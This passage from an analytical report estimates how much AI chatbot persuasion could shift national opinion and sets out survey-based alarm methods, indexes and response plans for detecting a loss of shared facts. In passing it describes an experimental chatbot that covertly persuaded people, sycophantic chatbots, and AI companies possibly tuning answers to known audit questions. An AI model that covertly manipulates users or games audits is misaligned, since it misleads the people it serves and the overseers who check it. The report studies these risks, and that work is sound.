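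| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions on British political issues | Moved towards the AI's side | 36–42% of the effect left after a month |
| Jaidka and colleagues | Discernment | +0.1 standard deviations | Gone after a week |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Warmth towards the other party | +0.46 standard deviations | +0.05 after a week |
| Kim and colleagues | Perceived distance between the parties | 9.6 points lower | Gone after a month |

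The pattern suggests that a chatbot can settle a particular question for a long time without making people any better at judging the next one. In a survey, scores would rise on anchor statements about long-running questions, such as whether vaccines cause autism, but stay the same on rotating statements about this month's rumours. An analyst who combined the two sets would see a small gain and could not tell where it came from.

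### From an experiment to a whole country

Even a large effect in an experiment may make little difference to a population. If only some people are exposed to persuasion and its effect fades, then

change in the national average = share exposed × effect on each person × share of the effect that remains

Suppose a quarter of adults are exposed, which is roughly the share of Americans who use chatbots every day, according to the Pew survey that Kotran cites. He also describes the figure as a quarter of the half who have ever used a chatbot. That would be an eighth of adults and would halve every number below.

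In the eight-week experiment, covert persuasion moved views by 1 point. If a quarter of adults were exposed and AI pushed them all the same way, the national average would move by 0.25 points. If it pushed the two parties apart, each party's average would move by 0.25 points and the gap between them would widen by 0.5.

A single open conversation moved views by 21 points, which would change the average by 5.25 points and the gap by 10.5. But these effects fade, so the table assumes that 40 percent remains after each month, in line with the result from Hackenburg and colleagues.

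| | Effect on each exposed person (points) | National average (points) | Partisan gap, if AI pushes the parties apart (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| One open conversation, straight after | 21 | 5.25 | 10.5 |
| After one month | 8.4 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| After two months | 3.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| After three months | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

After three months, the remaining effect of the open conversation would be only slightly larger than that of eight weeks of covert persuasion. People would also have their conversations on different days. If each exposed person had one at a random time during the past year, on average only about 9 percent of the effect would remain when a pollster called. The national average would be off by about 0.5 points, and the gap would be about 1 point wider.

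The decay rate is the least certain part of this calculation. It comes from a different study, which used an older model in another country and measured the decay for only the first month. Changes in conspiracy beliefs lasted at least two months, so some effects probably level off. If 40 percent of the open conversation's effect lasted indefinitely, the gap would stay 4.2 points wider.

The direction is uncertain too. The covert chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought, which would tend to narrow the gap between the parties. Suppose 80 percent of party A and 20 percent of party B favour a policy. If the chatbot moved each exposed person's view 1 point towards the other side, support would fall by 0.6 points among exposed people in party A and rise by 0.6 points among those in party B. With a quarter of each party exposed, the gap would narrow by 0.3 points. A sycophantic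 chatbot would widen the gap, but perhaps by less, given the evidence that AI weakens people's views more easily than it strengthens them.

Velez and colleagues measured opinions about an economic policy, not factual beliefs. Someone can learn that a tax cut raised the deficit and still support the cut. Factual beliefs might move more, since evidence produced most of the effect in the conspiracy experiments, or less, if most people already know the facts. The same formula also gives small effects for conspiracy theories. If 20 percent of adults believe a theory and one in ten of them has a debunking conversation as effective as those in the second experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, belief in the population falls only to about 19.6 percent.

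Whether AI persuasion matters outside the laboratory is disputed. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that in an AISI study of nearly 20,000 conversations, AI moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, but he argues that there is no evidence of such persuasion in the real world. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also thinks that real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest. They may be right, but a half-point change in the partisan gap would be far too small for an ordinary poll to detect, so the effect could be small or zero. By comparison, Democrats' trust in information from federal agencies fell by 31 points between 2024 and 2026, about 60 times that half-point change.

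## Detecting a change early enough to act

Chance alone moves a survey's figures by several points from month to month, so a lasting change in the shared baseline can go unnoticed for years. To catch one early, a pollster needs to know the smallest change the survey can detect and have a rule for adding up small signs of change as they arrive.

### The smallest change a survey can detect

Suppose a pollster asks 450 supporters of each party whether one statement is true, and about half of each party say yes. The standard error of the partisan gap, meaning the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one, is

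√(0.25 ÷ 450 + 0.25 ÷ 450) = 3.3 points

A change in the gap is the difference between two measured gaps, so its standard error is larger still, at 3.3 × √2 = 4.7 points. Researchers usually accept a change as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, a rule that lets chance mislead them 5 percent of the time. But if the true change were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all surveys would fall short of that line. For an 80 percent chance of crossing it, the true change has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The detection limit is therefore

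(1.96 + 0.84) × 4.7 = 13 points

Two such surveys could be expected to show a change in a 15-point gap only if it widened to 28 points or shrank to 2. Readers therefore learn very little from a newspaper report of "no significant change" between them.

If the pollster repeats the survey every month, pools each year's twelve surveys and compares one year with the next, the detection limit falls to 13 ÷ √12, or about 3.8 points. This requires 10,800 interviews a year and a long wait, because a change that begins in July affects only six of that year's twelve surveys.

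These figures are calculated as if everybody were equally likely to take part, which is never true. Pollsters reach some groups less often and have to count their answers more heavily, which makes the results less precise. A simple random sample of 1,036 people would have a margin of error of 3.04 points, but AP-NORC reports 4.1 points for its 2026 survey of 1,036 adults. The square of the ratio between these margins is about 1.8, so the survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 570 people. If each party's subsample loses as much precision, the detection limits rise from 13 points to about 18 for two single surveys and from 3.8 to about 5.1 for two years.

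Asking more questions recovers some of this. With 12 anchor statements and a correlation of 0.1 between a person's answers to any two of them, the standard error of the average gap is about 42 percent of that for a single gap. The yearly limit, with weighting, drops from 5.1 points to about 2.1. The pollster would have to average signed gaps, counting a gap as positive when each party favours the answer that suits it, because random errors in absolute gaps would not cancel out.

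Interviewing the same people in both surveys also makes smaller changes detectable. If their answers in the two surveys have a correlation of 0.6, the smallest detectable change falls from 13 points to about 8. But people who see the same anchor questions every few months may start looking up the answers, so a panel needs a steady supply of new members.

Even with all of these improvements, pollsters could not realistically detect the widening of about half a point that, by the estimate above, everyday AI persuasion might cause. To detect it on one question from one year to the next, they would need to survey about 314,000 supporters of each party every year, before any allowance for weighting.

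### An alarm that adds up small signs

Comparing surveys in pairs wastes information. If the gap is a few points above its old level in eight months out of nine, the run of high months is remarkable even though no single month is. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total of such deviations, a method that became a standard quality-control tool called the cumulative-sum chart. The method applies directly to a monthly survey, and *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explains it for statistics students.

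The pollster first fixes a baseline from earlier surveys, here a gap of 15 points with a standard error of 3.3. Each month, the pollster subtracts 15 from the measured gap and divides by 3.3, which gives the deviation z. Then the pollster updates two totals, both of which start at zero:

widening total = max(0, last month's widening total + z − 0.5)

narrowing total = max(0, last month's narrowing total − z − 0.5)

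The alarm goes off if either total rises above 4. The 0.5 is an allowance that pulls both totals back towards zero in ordinary months. The best allowance is half the size of the shift the pollster most wants to catch, so 0.5 suits a shift of one standard error. Neither total can fall below zero, so years without a change don't hide a later one.

In the invented example below, the true gap rises from 15 points to 18.3 at the start of month 4 and stays there.

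| Month | Measured gap (points) | Deviation z | Widening total | Narrowing total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 19 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 20 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 18 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 8 | 20 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 9 | 17 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 19 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 0 |
| 11 | 20 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 0 |

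The alarm goes off in month 11, the eighth month of the wider gap, although no single month was more than 1.5 standard errors from the baseline. The chart also dates the change to roughly month 4, the month after the widening total was last zero.

The software company SAS publishes a table of how long such alarms take to go off on average. The figures below are for an alarm that detects changes in either direction, with an allowance of 0.5.

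| True shift in the gap | Threshold 4 (months) | Threshold 5 (months) | Threshold 6 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 168 | 465 | 1,277 |
| Half a standard error (1.7 points) | 27 | 38 | 51 |
| One standard error (3.3 points) | 8.4 | 10.4 | 12.4 |
| Two standard errors (6.7 points) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Four standard errors (13.3 points) | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

An approximate formula in Bourazas gives almost the same results for a threshold of 4, with a false alarm every 169 months and a one-standard-error shift caught after 8.3 months. A rule that looked at each month separately and reacted only to an extreme value, set to produce false alarms equally rarely, would take about 25 months to catch the same shift. The single-month rule is slightly faster for a sudden jump of 13 points, so it makes sense to run both.

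False alarms arrive at irregular intervals, so even at an average of one every 168 months, there is about a 30 percent chance of one within the first five years.

### What the calculation leaves out

The published table assumes that the pollster knows the baseline and the standard error exactly. If the pollster forgets to account for weighting and uses 3.3 points when the real standard error is 4.5, deviations will look a third larger than they should. By the formula, false alarms will then come about once every 32 months instead of every 168.

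An error in the baseline does similar damage. If the pollster estimates the baseline from 12 monthly surveys, it will typically be off by about 0.29 standard errors, or 1 point. According to the SAS table, a baseline that is wrong by a quarter of a standard error brings a false alarm every 74 months. Wanless, Lai and Hicks (2025), in *Assessing National Information Ecosystems*, make the general point that nobody can tell how a system has changed without knowing its prior state. The pollster therefore needs two or three years of surveys before switching on an alarm.

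Elections are a bigger problem because they push the gap in the same direction for months at a time. The published figures hold only if each month's error is independent of the last. Bourazas gives the example of a one-directional alarm designed to go off falsely once every 200 readings. If half of each deviation carries over into the next reading, it goes off falsely once every 38. His remedy is to model the normal pattern first and apply the alarm only to what the model fails to predict. In the United States the pattern takes four years to repeat, so a survey that began in 2027 would cover only one presidential campaign by 2031. Until then, the pollster could announce in advance that an alarm within, say, six months of a national election will lead only to further checks.

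If the gap was widening by a point a year long before chatbots, a fixed baseline will eventually trigger the alarm without any new cause. It is better to keep the fixed baseline and, if earlier data show a steady trend, extend that trend to get the expected value for each month. Comparing each month with the average of the previous twelve can miss a slow change altogether. A gap that widened by 2 points a year would never be more than about 1 point above that average, even though it would be 20 points wider after a decade.

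Watching several readings increases the number of false alarms. Five independent readings with a threshold of 4 would produce a false alarm about every 34 months. Raising the threshold to 5 would lengthen that interval to 93 months and delay detection of a shift of one standard error by only two months.

The alarm also cannot show what caused the change. The pollster could apply it to the difference between chatbot users and non-users, since an election affects both, but that leaves far fewer people to compare. If a quarter of the 450 supporters of each party use chatbots every day, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' partisan gaps is 7.7 points, and the yearly detection limit for that difference is about 9 points before weighting. A design that is good at identifying the cause of a change will therefore usually detect the change late.

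### National indexes

Several organisations already publish country scores that look like early warnings, but most of these indexes rely on proxies, such as a country's institutions or people's perceptions, instead of direct measures. Esser, Solis and Chan (2026) report this in *Resilience and vulnerability to misinformation and disinformation in political information environments*, which compares ten indexes for the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Zurich. They describe the scores as "comparative diagnostics rather than estimates of disinformation prevalence". They also warn against reading too much into cross-national rankings, because the indexes rest on different theories and stress different parts of the information environment, and they often advise using several complementary measures together.

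In January 2026 the think tank Open Society Institute – Sofia published the latest edition of its Media Literacy Index, which ranks 41 European countries by how well they are likely to resist disinformation. Media freedom makes up 40 percent of the score, education 45 percent, trust in other people 10 percent, and online political participation 5 percent. The institute describes these components as predictors of media literacy and does not claim to measure media literacy itself. Denmark, Finland, Ireland and the Netherlands share the top score of 71, and Kosovo is last with 16.

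The index is reasonable for comparing countries. The institute found that people in low-scoring countries generally avoid the news more. In Bulgaria, which ranks 34th, 63 percent do so at least sometimes, compared with about 30 percent or less in several of the top countries. But the index is poorly suited to detecting change early, because much of its data is old. Scores in the international PISA school tests account for 40 percent of it, and the latest results available when the institute finalized its data in June 2025 came from 2022. Another 20 percent comes from Freedom House's press freedom scores, a series that ended in 2017. So more than half of a score published in 2026 reflects conditions in 2022 or earlier.

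The scores also change little. Between the 2023 and 2026 editions, 27 of the 41 countries moved by two points or less. Georgia rose three places with the same score because other countries' scores fell. And since the institute standardises each component across the countries, a decline that affected all of them equally would leave every score unchanged. AI could cause such a decline, since it reached most of Europe at about the same time.

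Ireland's experience suggests how much Open Society Institute – Sofia's index can miss. The country gained a point and rose from sixth place to third, but in 2026 trust in news there fell nine points in a year, according to Reuters Institute figures in The Global Filipino Magazine's *Fewer Filipinos believe the news*. The fall came after the index's data closed, but a later edition would also miss such a fall because the index doesn't measure trust in news.

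An index built from opinion surveys could detect a change faster. The epistemic vulnerability index, published in 2024, adds up three averages for each of 20 Western democracies: how often people think they come across false news, how much they distrust the news media, and how unable they feel to tell fact from falsehood. The three averages correlate closely enough to suggest that they reflect one underlying condition. Northern European countries score as the least vulnerable, and the United States, Spain and Eastern Europe as the most.

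Nobody has yet tested whether this index is stable over time, or how it reacts to an election or a change of government, and the surveys behind it all predate ChatGPT. It is also designed to detect only one of the three ways a society can lose a shared baseline, a rise in general doubt. Doubt should raise the index, because people would trust the media less and feel more confused. The index might not change if society split into two sides that were each sure of their facts. Because none of its three questions tests factual knowledge, a country whose people all confidently believed the same falsehood would look healthy.

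Other indexes are slower still. *Standing Firm?* (Choo and Solis, 2023) presents an index of media resilience in 17 countries of Eastern Europe and Eurasia. It came out in May 2023, but its data ended in 2020. According to the Prague think tank AMO, the Disinformation Resilience Index depends on desk research and long interviews with experts and officials. These methods give useful detail about a country's laws and media but cannot be repeated every month.

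### One score or several readings

A single score detects a change sooner when all the readings behind it move together. Suppose a pollster tracks five independent readings and each worsens by half a standard error. With an alarm threshold of 4, each reading on its own would take 27 months to set off the alarm. Their average has a much smaller standard error, so the same shift equals 1.1 standard errors of the average and sets off the alarm after about 7 months.

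Averaging the readings slows detection if only one of them changes. A shift of one standard error in a single reading moves the average by only 0.45 of the average's standard error, so an alarm on the average takes about 32 months, compared with 8 for an alarm on that reading alone. If the partisan gap narrowed by as much as general doubt rose, the two changes would cancel out in the average.

Composite scores also hide why countries differ. Greece and Romania both score 37 on the Media Literacy Index. Greece has the highest possible score for university enrolment and 25 on one of the press freedom measures, while Romania scores 32 for enrolment and 42 on the same press freedom measure. Ministries in the two countries should draw quite different conclusions from the same overall score.

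Whether a component should raise or lower an index can depend on the country. *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* argues that where politicians control much of the press, people who trust that press should count as less resilient. An index that always treats trust in the media as good would score a country higher if its government took control of broadcasters and persuaded the public to believe them.

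The Council of Europe's *Strengthening societal resilience to disinformation in Europe* assesses the conditions in a country, the policies the authorities say they have, and civil society's experience of those policies, then compares the three. It deliberately avoids a single score. If a ministry rates its media literacy programme highly and teachers have never heard of it, the contrast is more useful than an average of the two. Balčytienė and Horowitz, in *How to assess national resilience to online disinformation?*, likewise set 30 indicators side by side for Finland and Lithuania, and found that the choice of definitions and data affects the conclusions.

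Separate readings are better than a composite for an alarm, with the threshold raised to 5 to limit false alarms. A composite can be added as one more reading to catch small changes that all point the same way, but it should not be the headline figure.

### Whether supply moves first

Measures of what platforms and AI systems show people can be collected quickly, but most of the evidence suggests that the total amount of false content does not reliably predict a society's beliefs. For a single rumour, though, it must be roughly true that false content comes before false beliefs.

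Many people can see a false claim without believing it. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Misinformation & Disinformation* summarises a 2026 national study in Canada, which found that belief in conspiracy theories remains limited, although a small number of very active accounts make them highly visible. The claim about the Minnesota suspect that NewsGuard examined had four times as many views as the one about the alligator moat, but far fewer people believed it. The surge in AI-made campaign ads before the 2026 midterms produced no standout case of misled voters. Beliefs can also change without any change in the supply of false claims, as Republicans' and Democrats' views of the economy did when the presidency changed hands.

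A change in beliefs about vaccines can also lead to a rise in false posts about them. People who already distrust vaccines look for posts that support their doubts, and accounts that want an audience supply them.

Measures of the supply of misinformation also depend on how much effort goes into finding it. *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa counted AI-made misinformation in 1,294 fact-checks in at least ten languages. Such a count rises when there are more fakes, but also when newsrooms hire more fact-checkers or take a greater interest in AI.

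A direct test would compare monthly changes in the supply of false content with changes in belief one, two and three months later, and then compare changes in belief with later changes in supply. Survey error makes any link harder to detect. Suppose the true gap varies by about 2 points from month to month and has a correlation of 0.5 with the amount of false content the month before. With a survey error of 3.3 points, the measured correlation would be only about 0.26, even if the supply figures were perfect. The researcher would need nearly ten years of monthly surveys for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

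Testing individual claims would be faster. The pollster could ask people whether they believe each new false claim as soon as fact-checkers spot it, ask again four weeks later, and record how many views the claim gets in between. Testing 12 claims a month would provide 144 cases in a year. If widely viewed claims gained no more believers than the others, supply measures would lose most of their value as an early warning.

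Until someone runs that test, it is safer to treat supply as a leading indicator only for emergencies, which can be over before a monthly survey starts. EU DisinfoLab (2025), a non-profit that studies disinformation, updated an index that lets researchers quickly estimate the impact of a single unverified claim. A bank facing a rumour about its solvency needs such an estimate within hours.

### Ranking the indicators

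The table ranks the indicator families by their value for early warning about the shared baseline. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Rank | Indicator family | Speed | Sensitivity | Resistance to manipulation | Ability to point to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monthly factual survey, by party | 8–12 months for a shift of 3–5 points | Medium | High with a probability panel | Low |
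| 2 | Tests of whether people accept authentic reports and footage | 8–12 months | Medium | High with a probability panel | Medium |
| 3 | Audits of AI systems | Days | High | Medium, as companies may tune answers to known questions | High for what AI tells people, none for what they believe |
| 4 | Randomised experiments with AI use | Months | High for short-term effects | High | High |
| 5 | Panels comparing AI users with non-users | A year or more | Low | Medium, as people misreport their use | Medium |
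| 6 | Use of official figures in news and speeches | Weeks to months | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 7 | Trust in named institutions | Months | High, but mostly to elections | High | Low |
| 8 | Community Notes and requests to Grok | Days | Medium | Low, as X can change the rules | Medium |
| 9 | Prevalence of false content | Months | Low | Low, as it depends on search terms and platform access | Medium for visibly AI-made posts |
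| 10 | Counts of fact-checks | Weeks | Low | Low | Medium |
| 11 | Surveys of experts, or of how much misinformation people notice | A year | Low | Medium | Low |
| 12 | National indexes built from structural proxies | Years | Very low | Medium | None |

Factual surveys come first because they are the only method that measures the shared baseline itself, although other methods are faster or better at identifying AI as the cause of a change. An audit can find within a day that a chatbot has started giving the wrong unemployment rate. But if 40 percent of adults search with chatbots, one in 20 of them asks about unemployment that month, and half of those who ask believe the answer, only 1 percent of adults will have been misled.

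Community Notes would rank higher if researchers outside X controlled how the system works. Prevalence would also rank higher if more platforms supplied random samples, which most of them refused to give the SIMODS team. Trust polls are sensitive, but they swing by 30 points when the presidency changes hands, which makes them hard to use for detecting anything else.

Experts' opinions and people's own impressions rank low because they may change even when the amount of misinformation does not. IPIE's *Trust Under Threat* reports that 72 percent of 438 experts surveyed in 76 countries in the summer of 2025 expected the global information environment to get worse. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Report 2026* (2026) reports that more people in Germany than before said in autumn 2025 that they had encountered misinformation online. Either result could reflect more misinformation or just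 more news coverage of it. Pew's question about whether the parties can agree on basic facts has the opposite fault, since the answers barely changed in nine years.

### Who acts, and what a false alarm costs

A warning is of little use if people start debating its meaning only after it appears, because the party that benefits from current opinion will call it noise and the other will call it proof. The pollster should therefore publish the thresholds in advance, along with the names of those who have agreed to respond if one is crossed. The table shows what such an agreement could contain.

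| Reading | Threshold | Who acts | First step | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan gap or discernment on anchor statements | Either running total above 5 | Independent survey body | Larger follow-up survey, by statement | Nearly a year's fieldwork budget |
| Share of authentic items that people dismiss | Running total above 5 | News organisations and courts | Publish how they verify footage, and record claims that real evidence is fake | Staff time, and more doubt if they announce it too early |
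| Wrong answers from a chatbot on a question with one official answer | At least 5 in 100 repeats, two days running | The AI company | Correct the answer and link to the official source | A few days of engineering |
| Acceptance of an official figure by one party's media | Down 10 points for two quarters | Statistical agency | Explain the method and publish its record of revisions | Staff time |
| False claim about a bank, epidemic or attack | Rapid spread plus a real effect, such as a jump in withdrawals | Government communicators and the body concerned | Publish the facts within hours | The denial may spread the rumour |

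The chatbot threshold can be strict because readings are easy to take. If a system normally gets a question wrong 1 percent of the time, it will get it wrong at least five times in 100 on about one day in 290. An auditor who asked 200 questions 100 times each every day, and raised an alarm only when the same question had two such days in a row, would get about one false alarm a year.

Surveys leave much less room for error. Suppose a real shift of one standard error happens once a decade. With one reading and a threshold of 4, about 58 percent of alarms would be real. With five independent readings and the same threshold, false alarms would be more common, and only about 22 percent of alarms would be real. Raising the threshold to 5 brings the share back to about 44 percent, so most alarms would still be false.

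The first response to a survey alarm should be another survey. With 5,000 supporters of each party and a baseline pooled over two years, a follow-up could detect a change of about 3.4 points, close to the shift that typically sets off the alarm. Its 10,000 interviews would equal as many as 11 ordinary monthly surveys. It would take perhaps two months, which would put confirmation about a year after the shift began. The follow-up should include a face-to-face sample, because respondents copying chatbot answers could have set off the alarm, and it should report results for AI users separately, because a real change could have nothing to do with AI.

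A narrowing gap needs the same treatment. If discernment has held steady or improved, it makes sense to find out what worked and leave it alone. If discernment has fallen, fact-checkers should look for a shared error, starting with the statements on which both parties have moved.

Governments have a part to play in emergencies, and in Britain Pamment's *RESIST 3* gives government communicators a method for recognising, monitoring and countering false information. But it would be unwise for the same officials to run the survey alarm, because a government could use a warning about public error to discredit its critics, or suppress one that embarrassed it. *Designing for Resilience* (2025), from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, recommends that bodies dealing with threats to information be independent, pluralist, transparent and inclusive. Here that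 could mean a board with members from both parties, published data, and a budget that no single ministry controls. Money may be the hardest part, since lack of research funding has overtaken access to data as the main barrier that IPIE's experts report.

A false alarm costs money and can also mislead the public. Warnings about deepfakes can make people doubt genuine videos, and an announcement that the country no longer agrees on basic facts could similarly convince each party's supporters that the other side rejects figures it still accepts. The survey body should therefore publish every month's readings as routine statistics, including those that set off an alarm, but call a change confirmed only after the follow-up.
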